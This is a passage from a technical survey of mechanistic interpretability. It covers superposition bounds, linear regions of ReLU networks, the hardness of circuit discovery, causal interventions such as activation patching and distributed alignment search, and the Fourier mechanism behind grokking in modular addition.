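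In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Kaarel Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that this is compatible with the lower bound, though it seems to beat it, because "every pair" is one fixed function and the weights don't have to record a choice between functions. They also point out that the power is the eighth. For a million inputs, that means about 25 billion neurons before any constants, so the result is of little practical use at that size.

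Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out the constants for a related problem. A vector of $d$ numbers stores $m$ features in random directions, $k$ of them are on, and a separate unit reads the AND of each pair. To get every AND right with high probability, $d$ has to be at least about

$$k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2.$$

For a million features, the formula gives about 1,400 dimensions if ten are active and 20,600 if a hundred are. The 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream would be enough for about 25 active features. The compressed-sensing estimate for just storing a million features with a hundred active was about 920 dimensions, ignoring a constant. The formula is only approximate at these sizes, and it assumes random directions, whereas training could keep features that often occur together further apart.

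Whether training produces such efficient solutions depends on the loss function. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. As Shi and colleagues recount, training on squared error produced a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. Raising the error to the fourth power, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, produced one that handled all 100, though imperfectly. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons, the strongest output became the one for that other input in every pair they tried.

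### What the bounds imply for readable networks

The lower bound rules out a layer computing exponentially many features, because the information in the weights limits their number. But even a small fraction of 110 million features per layer would be far too many for anyone to read.

The counting argument also applies to explanations. An explanation detailed enough to reproduce a network's outputs is another description of the same function, so for most lists of $m'$ ANDs it also needs about $m' \log_2 m'$ bits, whatever encoding it uses. A short explanation has to leave something out unless the function is unusually regular.

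Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a whole family of functions and doesn't constrain any particular one. Language models may well compute unusually regular functions, since the rules of grammar and arithmetic are much more orderly than a random list of ANDs. A language model could therefore have a description far shorter than its weights, but these results can't show how much shorter.

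Hänni and colleagues found that suitable random MLPs already make the AND of every pair of features readable by a probe. A probe that detects "French and about food" therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute this combination.

### Regions of input space

Patterns of active neurons also divide the input space. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on, passing its value through, or off. The network computes the same affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) for all inputs that produce the same on-off pattern. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

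If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the three-neuron network above has five such regions. Three neurons have eight possible patterns, but neuron 2 is on whenever neuron 1 or neuron 3 is, which rules out three of them. The average for clause A follows a different formula in different regions:

| Neurons that are on | Average for A |
|---|---|
| none, or only 2 and 3 with $a_1$ off | 0, or $(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-1)/2$ |
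| only 2 | $(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-1)/2$ |
| 1 and 2, or all three | $(2x_1+2x_2+x_3+x_4-2)/2$ |

Increasing $x_1$ can therefore have no effect, some effect or twice that effect, depending on the region. The input's length matters as well as its direction. The input (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) gives an average of 0 for A, but doubling it to (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0) gives 0.6. In a purely linear network, doubling the input would double the result, so the average would stay at 0.

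The number of regions grows very quickly. One layer of $n$ ReLU neurons can divide a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions. For three neurons in a plane, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For 14,336 neurons and 4,096 dimensions, it is more than $10^{3{,}700}$. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the number can also grow exponentially with depth.

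The number of regions is an upper bound on the number of different affine maps. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one neuron, so their maps are usually similar. A direction can therefore keep its meaning across many regions, and steering vectors and probes rely on this.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues tested how much the regions matter. When they scaled up the activations at one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 for a photograph of a cougar, the predicted class changed to "cheetah", although the direction of the activations stayed the same. They then compared the on-off patterns of pairs of images and divided the number of differences by the distance between the activations. Images from different classes had slightly more boundaries between them per unit of distance than images from the same class. This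 difference grew towards the output in the trained network and was absent in an untrained one.

Other results favoured directions. Black and colleagues found groups of similar on-off patterns with a single meaning, but directions from a standard matrix method also mostly had a single meaning, in both InceptionV1 and the small language model GPT-2. They had predicted that a classifier's answer would change where boundaries were dense, but when they scaled activations up, it often changed where boundaries were sparse.

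The evidence suggests that directions work over a limited range of activations, and that region boundaries only partly mark where that range ends. Regions are less well defined in models such as Llama, because their activation function, SiLU, bends smoothly instead of switching on and off. Even in a ReLU network, a list of regions doesn't divide the computation into parts that someone could understand separately.

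### The cost of finding circuits

A network may contain a small, readable circuit that nobody can find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) determines whether an efficient search can exist for each of many kinds of circuit in MLPs.

An efficient search runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as NP-complete ones.

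| What to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | NP-hard, and probably harder than NP-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that produces the output of another run when given its activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
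| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neurons that fire for one list of inputs and not for another | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Unknown |

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard in shallower networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

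Circuits that must work for every input are harder to find because even checking a candidate is difficult. A single run is enough to check a circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs requires ruling out any counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere.

The last row of the table describes what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which takes few tests to find. To find one, we can remove the neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output, so if the empty one doesn't, the output must change at some step. The neurons present just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to it. By repeatedly halving the range in which the change must occur, we could find such a step among Llama-3.1-8B's nearly 460,000 neurons in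 about 19 tests. However, most of the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary.

Many practical methods are closer to this easy problem than to the search for the smallest circuit. A well-known method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through components one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that, because this method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. This would help explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings. The same argument applies to the more recent method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which also runs in polynomial time.

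These hardness results don't prove that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. Researchers prove a problem NP-hard by constructing special cases whose solutions would also solve a known hard problem. Here those cases are networks, and there is no obvious reason training would produce networks like them. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet modern solvers handle many large formulas from industry. Researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit problems into satisfiability and try those solvers.

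Adolfi and colleagues accepted that trained networks might have helpful structure, but thought the evidence available in early 2025 suggested otherwise. The 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues later found for verb agreement is more encouraging because a fast ranking method was enough to find it. Nobody has shown that it is the smallest possible circuit, but a circuit somewhat larger than necessary can still be useful. Checking a circuit on every possible input is therefore likely to be a bigger practical problem than finding the smallest one.

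## Causal inference: interventions and causal models

A probe can find information that a network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hidden neuron holds $x+y$, another holds $x+y+z$ and a third holds $z$, but the output copies only the neuron with the full sum. Changing the first neuron's value would therefore leave the output unchanged, even though a probe reads $x+y$ from it perfectly. The probe's result alone would wrongly suggest that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first and then adds $z$.

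Setting a neuron to a chosen value and checking the network's answer is an intervention, which overrides the value the neuron's usual causes would have given it. Causal inference studies what such interventions would do. Its basic object is the causal model, a list of variables with a rule that computes each one from its direct causes.

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for causal inference. An epidemiologist can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and some unmeasured cause may affect both who gets the treatment and who recovers. In a network, researchers can record every variable, set any of them exactly, and run the same input again. Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems". The difficulty is finding a simple causal description of a system with so many variables.

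### Direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediators to study gender bias in language models. A biased model prefers "she" to "he" after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" shifts the preference, and they asked how much of this shift passes through a particular neuron or attention head.

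The model's preference for "he" is $Y(w, m)$ when the prompt contains the word $w$ and the neuron has the value $m$, and $m_w$ is the value the neuron takes after $w$ without intervention.

- The total effect changes the word and lets the neuron respond: $Y(\text{man}, m_{\text{man}}) - Y(\text{nurse}, m_{\text{nurse}})$.
- The indirect effect keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives the neuron its value for "man": $Y(\text{nurse}, m_{\text{man}}) - Y(\text{nurse}, m_{\text{nurse}})$.
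- The direct effect changes the word but holds the neuron at its value for "nurse": $Y(\text{man}, m_{\text{nurse}}) - Y(\text{nurse}, m_{\text{nurse}})$.

The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. If the preference shifts only when the word and the neuron both change, the direct and indirect effects are zero, however large the total effect is.

Vig's group found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect on gender bias. Results like this made the method attractive because they identified specific components for researchers to study more closely.

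### Activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect in this way is now a standard technique called activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
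3. Compare the answer with the answer from an ordinary run. If it changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Researchers usually measure the change in the two answers' scores, since a single component rarely changes the top answer. Repeating the procedure for every layer and token position maps where the relevant information is.

The choice of prompts determines what such a map can contain. A component that represents the fact that a city comes next has about the same activation for both landmarks, so patching it has almost no effect, even though the model may be unable to answer without it.

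The effect of a patch also depends on how many positions it covers. Replacing the activations at every position of a layer produces exactly the total effect, because everything later in the network depends on them. Patching a single position can miss part of that effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched an early layer of a small Qwen model as it read film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone moved the model's judgement about half as far as patching the whole layer.

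A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the answer on these prompts. To test whether it is necessary, researchers patch in the other direction. They put the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and check whether the model stops answering "Paris". This test can give false negatives, because other components sometimes take over when one stops working.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

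In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to look for stored facts. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model could no longer answer, then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, was particularly effective at recovering the right answer. They concluded that these MLPs store facts, and changed individual facts by editing their weights.

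The success of the edits seemed to confirm the location, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits could also succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact. For replacing one fact with another, the tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

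Tracing and editing can point to different places in a network because tracing searches for activations that carry a fact during a run, while an edit only has to override the answer somewhere before the output. Successfully controlling a behaviour is therefore weak evidence about where it comes from, and the same problem affects more precise interventions.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching shows that a component matters, but to learn what it computes, researchers also need a hypothesis about the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where a useful theory has to describe a huge number of interacting low-level variables with a few high-level ones.

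An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, matching effects alone don't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore requires a separate part of the network for each variable.

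Geiger and colleagues test this with interchange interventions, which swap the same variable in the algorithm and in the network. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes $(x+y)+z$ and holds the partial sum $x+y$ at some location. The base input is 1, 2, 3, which gives 6, and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's gives

$$(4+5) + 3 = 12.$$

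If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation at that location from the source run to the base run should also make the network answer 12. Other hypotheses usually predict other answers:

| What the location holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$, which the network uses | 12 | 12 |
| $x+y$, which the network ignores | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |
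| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 18 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 15 |

The network from the start of this section fails the test, since swapping its first neuron leaves the answer at 6. But the first source can't distinguish $(x+y)+z$ from $x+(y+z)$, because 1 + (5 + 6) is also 12, so one successful swap is not enough. A proof has to cover every pair of base and source. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs.

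For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines this as the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a logic task in which a model must recognize, for example, that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A version of BERT solved 88.5% of the test problems, while an LSTM, an older type of network, solved 46.3%. The interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm from logic, which compares matching phrases and combines the results, but they revealed no such structure in the LSTM. Testing 14 intermediate variables at each of 11 layers of BERT took 154 experiments, which averaged more than an hour each.

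### Learning where to swap

These early experiments swapped whole neurons or whole vectors, although a variable may lie along a direction that no single neuron matches. Suppose a layer has two neurons that hold mixtures of the partial sum $s = x+y$ and of $z$:

$$a_1 = 0.6\,s - 0.8\,z, \qquad a_2 = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,z$$

The next layer computes $-0.2\,a_1 + 1.4\,a_2$, which equals $s+z$. The base input 1, 2, 3 gives the activations (−0.6, 4.2), and the source input 4, 5, 6 gives (0.6, 10.8). Replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives an output of 5.76, and replacing the second gives 15.24. Neither output equals 12, the sum of the source's $s$ (9) and the base's $z$ (3), so neither neuron holds the partial sum $s$. The projection of the activations onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is exactly $s$, and swapping only that projection gives the activations (3, 9) and the expected output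 of 12.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, to find such directions. DAS rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates the result back. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, this changes the base activation $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + R R^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

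where $h_s$ is the source activation. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. In both tasks in the original paper, the learned directions did at least as well as the best set of neurons from a brute-force search. Feucht and colleagues used the method in their study of weekday arithmetic.

DAS makes the search practical, but it selects directions because they produce the desired result, whereas a researcher who patches an attention head chooses the head before seeing the result. A high DAS score might therefore come from the search rather than from the network.

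### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed one way this can happen. They gave GPT-2 sentences with two names, where the model has to name the person who receives something. They trained a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in an MLP layer that earlier research had found contributed almost nothing to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

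Such a direction can combine two others that have nothing to do with each other:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The activations of the two prompts differ along $v_{\text{disconnected}}$, but changes along that direction don't affect later computation. They are the same along $v_{\text{dormant}}$, though a change there would affect the output. Patching along $v$ adds half of the difference along $v_{\text{disconnected}}$ to the activation along $v_{\text{dormant}}$, so the output changes through a pathway that the network wasn't using.

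Illusory directions can easily arise in MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP layer has 10,240 more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so changing neuron activations along at least that many independent directions has no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that almost any MLP between two components that communicate about a feature will contain an illusory direction for it. They also proved that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng's group used, which explains how an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

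In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop DAS, objected that a genuine variable can have the same geometry. For example, suppose one neuron in the adding network holds $s$, another holds $z$, and the next step adds them. Changes along (1, −1) don't affect the output, so that direction is disconnected. The first neuron's direction, (1, 0), is an equal mixture of (1, −1) and (1, 1). Let the base have $s=3$ and $z=6$, and the source have $s=6$ and $z=3$. Both sum to 9, so (1, 1) is dormant for this pair. Swapping the first neuron changes the answer from 9 to 12, and this effect is not an illusion, because the network does store $s$ in that neuron.

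We therefore can't settle the matter from the geometry alone. Makelov and colleagues accept that a layer could contain two real effects that cancel, but think it implausible that this happens in nearly every MLP. They also report that DAS found a direction in the residual stream for the same information about names, and that further experiments on the components that write and read it supported the result. Those experiments are more convincing evidence than a high patching score.

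### When a part does more than the whole

Another warning sign is a learned direction that changes the output more than replacing the entire activation does. This is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times the score for replacing the entire activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction. In the example with two neurons, swapping $s$ adds 3, swapping $z$ subtracts 3, and swapping both does nothing. A larger effect from one part therefore doesn't prove that a direction is illusory or show that DAS has isolated the concept more cleanly.

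They trace most of the excess to how researchers train DAS. The usual loss keeps rewarding a more confident answer, even after the output has moved as far as the real input would have moved it. On film reviews, one learned direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they trained DAS to reproduce the effect of the whole input, the excess in the final state mostly disappeared across fourteen models. A simple safeguard is to report, alongside every learned result, the effect of patching the whole state.

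### Maps that can fit anything

The rotation in DAS assumes that the network represents variables linearly, so it may not suit concepts that lie on curves. A more flexible map might capture them, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the test becomes meaningless if the map is completely unrestricted.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, given a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. The main assumptions are that different inputs never produce identical activations and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can work like a lookup table, assigning each activation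 the values that the algorithm's variables should have. When an intervention swaps in a variable's value from another input, the inverse map sends the new combination of values to an activation that produces the required answer, so the map itself can do all of the algorithm's computation.

The experiments, unlike the theorem, also covered networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps between a simple algorithm for the task with two names and the Pythia language models. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model they tested only began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's own.

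This repeats the earlier dispute about powerful probes, except that here a powerful enough map can implement anything an algorithm requires. Interventions have the same problem if researchers train them as freely as probes.

The best defence is a harder test, such as one with names that were absent from the training sentences. The flexible maps failed this test, although they had passed an ordinary one on new sentences with familiar names. How the test examples differ from the training examples therefore matters as much as whether they are new.

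Restricting the map to linear functions helps only partly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a linear map to combine two unrelated directions in a small language model, one that distinguished male from female subjects and one that changed verbs from singular to plural. With this map, swapping in a female subject produced a plural verb, as if the model followed a rule that "the woman" takes "are".

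That rule is implausible, but the same researchers found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B. In two-digit addition, a model might store a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 = 91, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Ordinary DAS can't find this variable, but the researchers found it with a slightly more flexible linear map. It lay in a plane where one direction detected carrying and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When they deleted the plane, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably adds without using this variable, though it might have compensated for the loss.

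### Many explanations for one small network

A separate problem is that several explanations can pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value fits the available evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

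Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

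Starting from an algorithm did not yield a unique explanation of the network in one experiment. Two different algorithms for XOR were tested by searching the network for groups of neurons that matched their variables. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and together they had 159 perfect matches in the same network.

The median number of explained circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but fewer than 2% of the networks in the size comparison had exactly one match with an algorithm.

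Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in connections that hardly matter, so the count overstates the problem. Large language models may also have less spare capacity for each task than a network that computes only XOR. Even so, the standard test accepted two algorithms with different intermediate steps, and these are different explanations.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Wu's group defended DAS partly because its results let researchers predict and control behaviour, whether or not those results describe the only mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue more generally against looking for one true way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one.

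This is a good reason to accept explanations at several levels, since an account of an organ and an account of its molecules can both be true. But it doesn't apply to the XOR result. If one algorithm requires a network to compute "both inputs are true" and another doesn't, the two conflict at the same level.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such differences matter because explanations that agree on every tested prompt can still make different predictions about new ones. Success on a test therefore supports a claim about new situations only if the test has ruled out the alternatives that would fail there. They recommend addressing non-identifiability with more causal reasoning, because it clarifies which alternatives remain and what evidence would exclude them.

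They organise the evidence with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, and use refusal as an example:

| Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|
| Association: do these activations differ when the model refuses? | A probe can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention: does changing them change how often it refuses? | This change affects refusal on the kinds of prompt tested |
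| Counterfactual: would changing them have made it refuse this particular request? | The change would have worked in this one case |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. For example, researchers may describe a successful patch as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour, when it shows only that one circuit is sufficient.

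They don't require every explanation to be unique in every detail. A classifier only needs the right information to be linearly available, and steering only needs the right subspace, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from its neighbours. This is a sensible compromise between requiring a single true explanation and accepting any explanation that works.

One method can provably recover a concept such as sentiment from pairs of texts, but only if the data contains the right variation. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. For a concept such as deception, it is hard to know whether any dataset has the variation needed.

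Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any activation changed. It is harder to test whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, because the researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

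### The choice of variables

Causal methods let researchers answer two kinds of question that a probe can't. The first is whether a particular part of a network affects a particular output on given prompts, which researchers can answer exactly with a few extra runs. The second is whether a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the network's output after activations from another run are swapped in.

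However, someone has to propose the algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates. Even for XOR, they counted 56 formulas that a network with three layers could implement. The test inputs are another choice. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. (How to measure the chance of a false result is a question for a later section.)

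Researchers also have to decide whether a variable inside the network is a neuron, a direction, or a position on a curve. If a concept lies on a curve, swapping along a straight line has the same drawback as steering along one. Causal inference can test a choice of variables, but the choice usually comes from another tradition.

The choice of variables in a causal model can determine which algorithms an experiment can distinguish. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the starting day or the offset in Llama-3.1-8B's weekday arithmetic, the results fit two algorithms equally well. One counts around a seven-day cycle, and the other computes an ordinary sum and converts it to a day at the end. Both predict the same answer for every such swap. The researchers could tell them apart only because they also treated the ordinary sum as a variable.

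## One example analysed by several methods: addition modulo a prime

The traditions have mostly studied different networks, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree or have looked at different things. Networks trained on modular addition are the main exception. Such a network takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and has to produce the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

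Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on this task. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and the network was trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

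### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The network then does the following:

1. The embedding turns the inputs into $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these and combine the products:
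$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb, \qquad \sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$
3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score
$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$
4. The network adds up the scores for a few frequencies, and the $c$ with the highest total wins.

We can check this by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with $k=1$. The number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) on the circle and 4 sits at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2, the right answer. The scores are:

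| Frequencies | $c=2$ | $c=1$ or 3 | $c=0$ or 4 | $c=5$ or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but using more widens the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. This matters more for addition modulo 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

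Neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers, predicts something like the table's last row, with every wrong answer equally far from the right one. This arrangement requires $p-1$ dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on this task contradict the prediction because they end up with two-dimensional circles.

### Testing the Fourier account

Fourier analysis writes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. It can do this for any list, so waves in the weights are not evidence of anything by themselves. The surprise was how few there were. Out of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding used six, and later parts of the network used five of those. Nanda and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss:

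| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted single-frequency formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activations that carry the five sines and cosines | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

The improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the loss was already only $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, but they suggest that whatever the account left out was noise.

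One step was missing. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects, this work did not explain how ReLU neurons, which can't multiply, produce the products in step 2. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out an answer for a simpler network without attention. Each neuron settles on one frequency and one phase $\phi$, a shift around the circle, and its output weights have the phase $2\phi$. For their theory they replaced ReLU with squaring, so that a neuron computes

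$$\big(\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi)\big)^2,$$

which contains the term $\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)$. If we multiply by the output weight $\cos(wc+2\phi)$ and average over neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle, most terms cancel and leave

$$\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos w(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos w(2b-c).$$

The right answer therefore gets a peak twice as high as the false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. The neurons add correctly only in combination. *Modular addition without black-boxes* gives a related account for ReLU, in which the neurons approximate an integral.

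### Before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could track how it formed. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and the training loss with those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, while its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed what the network had memorised. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks didn't grok.

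So the jump in accuracy came after the general solution had formed. This is probably the best argument for grokking as an interpretability case, since the ordinary loss curves could not have shown it. But the measurements need the final frequencies, which are known only once training is over, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure that does not need the final frequencies. It averages each hidden feature over all pairs with the same sum and calculates how much of the feature's variation remains. This works for any set of frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the answer depends on the sum.

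He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that happened to start strongest and with the best-aligned phases comes to dominate.

### Representations and cosets

The integers modulo a prime form a group under addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements in which every combination can be undone. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination.

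Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve any such task by looking up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplying them, and scoring each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Fourier account is a special case. The proposal also implies that the output scores for $S_5$, where ordinary waves don't apply, should be sums of traces. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores.

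Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same architecture on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort permutations into cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, all the permutations that put a given object in a given place form a coset. Apart from a trivial one-dimensional case, they found no sign that the network multiplies matrices.

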